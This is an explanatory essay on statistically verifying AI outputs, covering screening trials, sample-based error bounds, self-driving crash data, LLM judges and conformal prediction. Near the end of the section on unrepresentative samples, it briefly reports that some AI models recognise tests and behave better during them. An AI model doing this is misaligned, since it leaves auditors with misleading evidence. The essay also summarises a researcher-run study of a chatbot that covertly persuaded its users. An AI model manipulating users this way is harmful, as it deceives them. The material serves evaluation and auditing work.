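A single mammogram reading is hard to check, even though the images either show signs of cancer or don't. In Swedish screening, the usual check is a second radiologist, who has to examine the same images from the beginning. Freivalds' test checks a matrix product with a small fraction of the work of computing it, but the second radiologist has no similar shortcut, and both radiologists may miss a tumour that is hard to see.

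Later events do not always show whether the first reading of a mammogram was wrong. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who knew about the cancers reviewed 46 such cases. They agreed that 17% were clear misses and 41% had been invisible. The other 41% showed minimal signs that a reader could reasonably have ignored.

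*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) used only two categories for 119 Swiss cases and classed 31% as potentially missed. The share of errors therefore depends partly on where reviewers set the threshold. The same applies to the software patches that professional developers could not agree on.

Language models don't remove the disagreement. Toma and Yusupov describe an experiment in which five models graded one another's readings of the same brain scan. One grader classified the stroke as recent and another classified it as old, and the two diagnoses would call for different treatment.

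### When the test would do harm

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that use an electrocardiogram to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Doctors examine the arteries directly by threading a thin tube into them, which occasionally causes bleeding or a stroke. They can't justify doing this to everyone a model classifies as healthy, so they test mainly patients who already seem ill.

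The resulting *verification bias* can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and doctors test everyone the model flags but only 10% of the others.

| | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 80 (all tested) | 90 (all tested) |
| Not flagged | 20 (2 tested) | 810 (81 tested) |

Suppose doctors test every patient a model flags as ill but only 10% of those it clears. The model finds 80% of all ill patients, but among those tested it appears to find 80 of 82, or 98%. It correctly clears 90% of all healthy patients, but among those tested it appears to clear only 81 of 171, or 47%. If the doctors chose the 10% at random, an analyst can correct both figures by counting each of those patients ten times. If they chose patients because of symptoms that nobody recorded, the corrected figures will also be wrong.

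### Judging a sample or measuring an effect

When checking every case is impossible, developers can validate a system on a population in two ways. One is to have experts judge a sample of cases, which is expensive. The hospital in Groningen did this by having planners make a full manual plan for every fifth patient, and Monedo did it with its random loans. Each sampled case gets its own verdict, so developers also learn which outputs were wrong and can look for the reasons.

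Sometimes researchers can observe only a system's total effect. They compare a group that used the system with a group that did not, but they cannot tell from any single case whether the system made the difference. For example, MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the AI also helped them look for suspicious areas.

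*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
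| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Doctors know that each of the 82 had cancer, but not whether standard reading would have found it. Other radiologists could reread the women's images, but they might again disagree about what was visible.

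The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. But the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. It did show that screening with AI can do about as well while reducing radiologists' reading load by 44%.

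Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. So most of the additional cancers probably would not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped these women, or some of the tumours may never have caused harm. The expert panel considers a benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Even if that is right on average, we can't tell from the trial which women benefited.

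Persuasion is even harder to trace in one person, because opinions change for many reasons. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

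Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the shift was 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

A test of single conversations would thus have greatly overstated the danger this chatbot posed in daily use. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it do so. Low exposure was only part of the explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

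The result does not cover every form of covert persuasion. The participants knew they were in a study, the issue was not prominent, and the researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained. A more forceful chatbot might persuade more people, but users would be more likely to notice the bias. Users found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

### How the boundary moves

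An output that nobody can check today may become checkable when someone finds a new source of evidence. For example, a hospital may not know what happened to patients who went elsewhere for later care, but linking its records with those of other hospitals can recover some of the missing outcomes. Mansouri experimented with loans whose repayment outcomes were known but deliberately hidden. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen to be the most informative, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty caused by hiding them. Revealing the same number at random removed only 16%.

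Public data can sometimes be used to estimate the outcome of a rejected option. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) evaluates a program that decides whether to make trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. After the program rejects a trade, the market price still shows roughly how the trade would have turned out, though the trade itself might have moved the price. A lender can't check a rejected loan this way, because a loan that nobody granted has no repayments to observe.

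A certificate can have the same effect, as Lean code would for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for referees to read.

Faster outcome measures also help, though they may measure something slightly different. Screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but counting deaths would take many more years than counting interval cancers. Even with the faster measure, MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its final results in 2026, and the AI had changed by then. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the trial used version 1.7. On Norwegian data, that version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

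Checking a different property of the output can also help. Anyone can read what a chatbot wrote, even though a single reply doesn't show whether it changed a reader's mind. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a second language model checked whether each mention of basic income fitted the conversation and removed some that seemed forced. The researchers suggest that independent auditors could send chatbots the same questions over time and look for answers that become more political.

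## How much does a tested sample say about outputs nobody checked?

Suppose an AI system has answered 100,000 customer questions. Experts check 250 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. This limits how many of the other 99,750 answers are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't prove that they are all right.

### The 3/n rule

If a share e of all outputs is wrong, a random output is right with probability 1 − e, and n independent ones are all right with probability (1 − e)^n. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. After a clean sample, the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

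(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the bound is roughly

e = 3/n

If the sample contains k errors, the bound is the error rate at which a sample would contain k errors or fewer only 5% of the time:

Σ (i = 0 to k) [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] e^i (1 − e)^(n − i) = 0.05

| Outputs checked | Bound with no errors | With one error | With five errors |
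|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.035% |

If all 250 sampled answers are correct, up to about 1,200 of the 100,000 (1.2%) could still be wrong. That percentage would be almost the same for a million answers, because it depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of unchecked outputs.

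The 95% confidence describes the method, which sets the bound too low for at most one sample in 20. The probability that this particular system's error rate is below 1.2% also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

A sample is a poor way to show that a batch contains no errors. If exactly one output in a batch of 10,000 is wrong, experts have to check 9,500 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

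Where the sample comes from also matters. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study programs that select documents for people to review, for example in a lawsuit. They prove that checking the selected documents, however many, can't establish an upper limit on the number of relevant documents the program discarded. Auditors have to sample the discarded documents. To rule out the possibility that m or more of the N discarded documents are relevant, they must check a number roughly proportional to N/m, whatever method they use.

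A low error rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose an audit shows that a program screening for relevant documents wrongly discarded at most 0.5% of all documents. If only 1% of the documents are relevant, the program may have missed half of them.

Auditors also need to fix the program and the sampling rule before they see the results. A team that keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors will eventually get one by luck, even if the system has not improved.

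### Failure rates too low to test

Software that controls an aircraft may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take about 30 billion hours of testing with no failures.

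Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, which is to repair a program each time it fails and predict its later reliability from the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

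Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If people know nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing, they can give it only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

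Extrapolation may work better for language models, because a query can provide more information than a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated each test query's probability of producing a harmful reply. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast the risk for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts still assume that the trend continues and that users ask the kinds of questions that were in the test.

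### How far a car has to drive

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. The 3/n rule gives the same figure. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

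Demonstrating a modest improvement takes much longer. If the cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 500 years to cover that distance.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for the figure of 11 billion miles, because the cars would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But for cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the approximation gives only about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million required for cars with no deaths at all.

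By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Some of the counts below were calculated from the differences it publishes.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
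| With an airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| With any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets. Three serious crashes are enough to support a conclusion because, by the method used in the table of bounds, they are compatible with an expected number of at most about 7.8, which would still be 87% fewer than for human drivers.

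Waymo acknowledges that the data can't yet support a separate claim about deaths. The company's total distance is slightly below Kalra and Paddock's minimum, so even a record with no deaths would not quite show that its death rate is below the 2013 national average.

The comparison also excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get little snow. It combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller.

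Another possible problem is that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which makes the injury figures look better. But Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments were also 82% less frequent.

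An independent study supports the main conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

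Several companies reported 736 crashes in total, and researchers at IIHS kept only the 22% that they judged a person would probably have reported. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish how far their cars drive without a human driver.

Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, and these are evidence of its safety along with its driving record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, includes the argument that the realistic question is how much road experience adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Strong safety claims are still hard to prove this way, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

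### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Waymo can tell whether an airbag deployed, but judging a written answer may take an expert. Developers often use a language model as a cheaper judge. If they know its error rates, they can correct for them. As with any check, the share of outputs that the judge accepts is s = (1 − e)(1 − r) + ea. Solving this for the system's error rate gives

e = (1 − r − s) / (1 − r − a)

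Suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, 90% of right ones, and 83% of all answers. Counting its rejections would put the share of wrong answers at 17%, but the formula gives (0.90 − 0.83)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 10%.

The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in *a* and *r*. If *r* were 8% instead of 10%, the estimate would be 12.5%, and if *r* were 12%, it would be about 7.4%. Experts therefore have to measure the judge's error rates precisely. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

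[s(1 − s)/M + (1 − e)² r(1 − r)/n₁ + e² a(1 − a)/n₀] / (1 − r − a)²

where M is the number of outputs the judge assesses, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong outputs on which experts have tested the judge. Using the judge on more outputs reduces only the first term. The denominator is small if the judge accepts wrong outputs almost as often as right ones, which makes all three terms larger.

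In the example, using the judge would take about 2.2 times as many expert labels as having experts assess a random sample directly, even if the judge's work were free and unlimited. The judge would save labels only if it were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions to test how often using a judge reduces the number of expert labels needed. It did so for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models, and for none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have required four times as many expert labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was more useful as a judge of Llama-3.1-8B,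 an old and much weaker model, saving about 31% of the labels. These calculations leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure *a*, so the real savings would be smaller.

In direct audits, auditors can use a model's stated confidence to reduce the number of outputs they need to label. They group the outputs by confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each result by the size of its group. The models were often far too confident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the confidence only determines the groups.

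With 200 labels for GPT-5.5, the typical error of the estimate was 2.5 percentage points when each group's sample was proportional to its size. By the standard formula, an ordinary random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points. Checking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many labels went to small groups.

### A few expert labels and many machine labels

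The same judge can be more useful in a different method. In *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge assesses all the outputs and experts assess a random sample. The estimated error rate is

(share of all outputs the judge rejects) + (share of the sample that experts find wrong) − (share of the sample the judge rejects)

Suppose the judge rejects 17% of 100,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, experts find 48 wrong answers and the judge rejects 82. The estimated share of wrong answers, which can be calculated without knowing *a* or *r*, is 17% + 9.6% − 16.4%, or 10.2%. The judge rejects too many answers overall, but it does so at about the same rate in the sample, so subtracting its sample rejection rate removes this bias.

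A judge can't bias this estimate, but a bad one makes it noisier. With the judge in the example, the basic method would need about 17% more expert labels than a random sample without a judge. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, about 0.45 here, the judge would save about 31% of the expert labels. The judge does better than in the previous method because the experts' verdicts now measure the system's error rate directly, and the judge only reduces the noise. But Choi and colleagues note that the weight is uncertain when there are few labels.

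### Verifying a company's claim

A company usually has more money and data than the people who audit it. Suppose it claims that its system answers 60% of a set of hard questions correctly, and an auditor wants to know whether this is true to within one percentage point. If g is this tolerance, the auditor would normally have to score about 1/g² answers, or 10,000. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how the company can do most of this work even if the auditor doesn't trust it. The simplest version has four steps:

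1. The auditor draws about 10,000 new questions and sends them to the company.
2. The company runs the system and reports which answers were right.
3. The auditor checks that the reported results add up to about 60%.
4. The auditor chooses a few hundred of the answers at random and scores them independently.

To raise the result by one percentage point, the company would have to misreport at least 1% of the scores. By the 3/n rule, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false score, so the auditor has to score only about 1/g answers. As with Freivalds' test, the company must commit to its scores before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

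The auditor still needs about 1/g² new questions, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no conversation with the company can reduce this number in general. Fewer questions can be enough if both sides use a program that generates the test data, but then the result holds only for generated data.

The two sides may also disagree in good faith about some answers. The method works only if the tolerance is more than twice their average disagreement. If they would score 3% of the answers differently, the auditor can't verify the claim with a tolerance of 6 percentage points or less. This is a serious limit for tasks such as reading mammograms, where experts often disagree.

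Two parties with opposing interests can reduce the auditor's work further. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), an auditor has to choose the better of two models with help from two parties, at least one of them honest. The auditor draws some inputs, and both parties report the models' outputs and the right answers. If their reports differ, the auditor checks one of the disputed values and trusts the party that was right. One expensive experiment, such as determining how two proteins interact, can therefore be enough.

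The method can find the better of two models even when both are almost always right. The parties then help the auditor draw a random sample from the rare inputs on which the models differ, in a way that reveals cheating. But an honest party may need an impractical amount of computation to do this.

The assumed honesty has to include being correct, because if both parties believe the same wrong answer, their reports agree and the auditor doesn't check it.

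Comparing two systems can take far fewer checks than measuring either one's accuracy. In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), two ways of producing reports on electricity demand gave different answers for only five of 48 reports. Checking those five proved that the two methods were equally accurate on the whole batch. But when the researchers checked all 48, they found that each method was right only eight times.

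### When the sample is not representative

All these methods assume that the sample resembles the outputs that people will rely on. A test of the same model on a different task may be a poor guide. Bui and Mai describe two models that each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly. When these models reviewed another model's answers, of which 786 were correct, one raised the number of correct answers to 813 and the other lowered it to 762.

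Inputs can also change after the test. Suppose a system has passed 3,000 random checks without an error, so its error rate is probably below 0.1%. If 2% of its later inputs are of a kind the test didn't include, it might get all of them wrong, which could raise its error rate to as much as 2.1%.

Software updates raise a similar problem. In Groningen, 27 of the 78 patients had plans from the new version of the planning software. Even if all 27 were good, they alone would show only that fewer than about 10.5% of the new version's plans are bad. The 51 earlier plans are relevant only to the extent that the two versions behave alike, and the hospital needs other evidence for that.

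Errors often come in clusters, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, the dose program was wrong for all five lung plans that used one particular beam. If a sample consists of groups of m similar cases, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, it is worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Suppose 3,000 checks come from 100 hospitals with 30 patients each. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 770 independent cases, and a clean result gives a bound of about 0.4% instead of 0.1%. If all patients at a hospital always had the same result, the sample would be worth only 100 cases and the bound would be 3%.

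Failures can also cluster in time. A faulty update could affect every car in a fleet on the same day, and years of data on separate crashes provide little evidence about how likely that is.

Recent AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use, so even a large sample with no errors may be misleading. Auditors can avoid this by sampling outputs from real use afterwards, since a model can't predict which ones they will pick. But they will then find some errors only after people have relied on the outputs.

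## Can a statistical guarantee be narrowed to the case at hand?

A random sample gives one error rate for all of a system's outputs, but a user wants to know about one of them. Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and statistical methods can turn these scores into guarantees. The guarantees are still averages, but sometimes over a much smaller group of outputs.

### What a confidence score means

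Suppose a language model gives an answer a 95% chance of being right. If its confidence scores are calibrated, 95% of the answers with that score are right. Researchers can test calibration only over many cases. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

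| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 (85%) | 10 points |
| 65% | 400 | 240 (60%) | 5 points |

In this example, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

Choi and colleagues asked eight models to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and give a confidence score with each answer. All eight were too confident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, and another model's was 59.6 points above.

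Developers can correct overconfidence if they have enough labelled answers, for example by replacing a stated 95% with the 85% they observed. But a calibrated score can still be useless for telling cases apart, like a constant 50% forecast in a place where it rains every second day. In the example, a model that always stated 75%, the overall share of right answers, would have a calibration error of zero. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It would be 0.1875 for the constant 75% and 0.1725 for corrected confidences of 85% and 60%.

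### Answering only when confident

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise leaves the case to a person. With a threshold of 90%, the model in the example would answer 600 of the 1,000 questions, and its error rate would fall from 25% to 15%.

The threshold is a weak per-case check. It accepts 90 of the 250 wrong answers (*a* = 36%) and rejects 240 of the 750 right ones (*r* = 32%). Raising the threshold usually means fewer errors among the answers given, but also fewer answers. Researchers call the share of cases the system answers its *coverage*, but "answer rate" is clearer here because "coverage" has a different meaning in the next method.

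Some methods limit the probability that a system both answers and is wrong. This limit can mislead when the system rarely answers. A system that answered only 5% of questions, and got all of those answers wrong, would meet a limit of 5%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore argues for measuring correctness among the questions a system answers.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

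*Conformal prediction* adds a range or a set of possible answers to a prediction, with a guarantee about how often it will contain the truth. Its simplest version is *split conformal prediction*. Suppose a doctor wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, with a range that is right 90% of the time:

1. Researchers train a model on some of their past patients and hold back the others, say 99.
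2. For each of these 99, they calculate a score, the distance between the predicted and the actual fall in blood pressure.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 6 mmHg (millimetres of mercury).
4. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the doctor reports a range of 6 to 18.

The new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The range contains the true value if that rank is at most 90, which has a 90% probability. With n held-out cases and a target of c, researchers take the score with rank (n + 1)c, rounded up. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states that if no two scores are equal, the probability that the range contains the true value, called its *coverage*, is between c and c + 1/(n + 1).

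This guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of patients. A bad model has larger errors, so its ranges are wider, but they contain the truth just as often. The only assumption is that the new patient and the held-out ones are *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the patients or in the model can violate this assumption.

When the answer is a category, the method returns a set of labels, which for a spam filter might contain "spam", "legitimate", both or neither. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested this with a target error rate of 5% and 999 held-out messages. The error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% over eight random splits of the data. Some variation is normal, because the guarantee also averages over the choice of held-out cases. Vovk's more exact bound gives the true error rate a 95% chance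 of being below about 6.2% with 999 held-out cases.

### What an average of 90% can hide

If a method has 95% coverage for nine patients in ten and 45% for the tenth, its average is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The guarantee holds overall, but a patient in the smaller group gets a range that is wrong more often than right. In Vovk's experiment, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.6% for legitimate messages and 9.1% for spam.

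Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found the same problem in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They predicted brain measurements and test scores up to four years ahead for patients in two long-running studies. With one cut-off for everyone, coverage was more than a percentage point below target for 44% of the high-risk groups they examined. In one of the studies, where the target was 90%, coverage was 90.6% for men, 82.5% for patients with the most severe symptoms, and 64% for patients who had severe symptoms and also carried a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease.

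Severely ill patients had more extreme forecast errors, so they needed wider ranges. A larger sample of the whole population would not have helped, because the single cut-off would still have been too low for them.

### Why no method can guarantee every case

It would be better to have 90% coverage for every individual patient. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, building on a result by Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. The proof applies when patients' measurements vary so finely that no two patients are exactly alike. For a method that returns a set of possible diagnoses, it goes roughly like this:

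1. Pick a patient and any diagnosis, however implausible, such as malaria.
2. Consider only people whose measurements are almost identical to the patient's. Make this group so small that the data almost certainly include nobody from it.
3. Imagine a second population that differs from the first only in that everyone in this small group has malaria.
4. Data from the two populations will almost always look the same, so the method will almost always treat the patient in the same way.
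5. In the second population, the patient's set must include malaria at least 90% of the time. It must therefore do so in the first population too.

The same argument works for every other diagnosis, so if there are ten possible diagnoses, the average set must contain at least nine. When the method predicts a number instead, the average length of its ranges must be infinite.

In practice, doctors assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, which rules out the second population. Lei and Wasserman show that under such assumptions, coverage for individuals can approach the target as data accumulates. But the conclusion depends on the assumption, which is hardest to test for unusual patients because there are few others like them.

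Guaranteeing coverage for every large group is almost as hard. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a method that must have 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A method with 99.5% coverage overall would meet this requirement, because even if all its errors fell on one such group, they would affect only 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better, so the ranges have to be very wide.

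### Guarantees for chosen groups

A useful guarantee is possible for groups of cases that researchers choose in advance. The simplest method is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group from its own held-out cases. When Vovk did this for spam and legitimate messages, the average error rate was close to 5% for both.

Each group then needs its own held-out cases, at least 19 for 95% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage. With only 18, 95% coverage would require the 19th-ranked score, which doesn't exist. Both figures are bare minimums, and Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100.

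When a group has too few cases, Zhong and colleagues' method uses the group's largest score as the cut-off. This gives coverage of only n/(n + 1) for a group of n cases, or 83% for a group of five. With a target of 95%, separate cut-offs for each group covered only 72.5% of visits by the most severely ill patients, less than a single cut-off for all patients did.

To get more from the same data, the researchers then combined forecast errors from ten rounds of training and testing. This raised the typical number of cases per group from about 17 to 78 and the coverage for severely ill patients to 95%. Their ranges were about 1.6 times as wide as those from a single cut-off. But the group of severely ill carriers of the gene variant still had only about 12 cases, and its coverage remained at about 91%.

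Groups can also overlap. An 85-year-old man with severe symptoms belongs to at least three groups, and each may need a different cut-off. Barber and colleagues propose using the widest range that any of his groups requires. This works well if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. If the collection can separate the cases in almost any way, the earlier impossibility result applies.

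*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to probabilities. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For instance, if a model predicts a 20% risk of illness, about 20% of the women over 70 who receive that prediction should become ill, and so should about 20% of the smokers who receive it.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calculates how much data multicalibration needs. To keep calibration error at or below ε, it needs about 1/ε³ cases if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with about 1/ε² for plain calibration. For an error of 1 percentage point, that is about a million cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a small fixed number of groups, about 1/ε² cases are still enough, but the constant can be large because ten overlapping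 groups can divide the population into as many as 1,024 parts.

### Filtering what a language model writes

A language model's answer usually contains several claims, and a right answer can be worded in many ways, so giving a set of possible answers is often impractical. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to this case in 2024. Their method splits an answer into single claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. For each held-out question, researchers find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. To meet a target of 90%, they then choose a threshold high enough for about 90% of those questions. For a new question from the same source, there is at least a 90% probability that all the remaining claims are true.

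*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on biographies, mathematics problems and questions typed into search engines, with reference texts supplied to the models. At high factuality targets, the filters often deleted so much that little or nothing useful remained. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee.

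The filters also failed when the held-out cases differed from the new ones. If researchers set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered another model's answers, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones had a similar effect. Adding enough false claims to the held-out answers brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

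*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole answers whose claims all score well, instead of deleting claims. This method stayed close to the target and produced more useful answers than filtering, especially when the claims depended on one another. In a mathematical argument, for example, deleting one step can make the later steps impossible to follow.

Even a method that meets its target does so only on average over questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that the standard approach uses the same threshold for every prompt. A method with a 90% guarantee can therefore succeed almost every time on easy questions but much less often on hard ones.

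### When a second model disagrees

A model's own confidence is least useful when the model is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model can help. The second model reads the first one's answer, and the researchers calculate how improbable it found the words:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability the second model gave to token t. If it gave every token a probability of 50%, the surprise is 2, and if it gave each one 1%, the surprise is 100. They also measured how uncertain the second model was at each token. Neither measure requires the second model to write anything or anyone to label answers.

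The table gives the average AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones. For the second model, it shows the better of the two measures.

| Task | First model's own uncertainty | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 0.595 | 0.727 (surprise) |
| Trivia with a source text | 0.732 | 0.743 (uncertainty) |
| Trivia without a source text | 0.779 | 0.750 (surprise) |
| School mathematics | 0.584 | 0.623 (surprise) |

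The second model helped considerably on the multiple-choice questions, even when it was not much more capable than the first. Some of the best results on those questions came from pairing models of the same size from different developers. Elsewhere the second model made little difference, except that a more capable one helped on trivia with a source text.

The method fails when both models make the same mistakes. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the second model's surprise had an AUC of 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.85. All the models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for current models.

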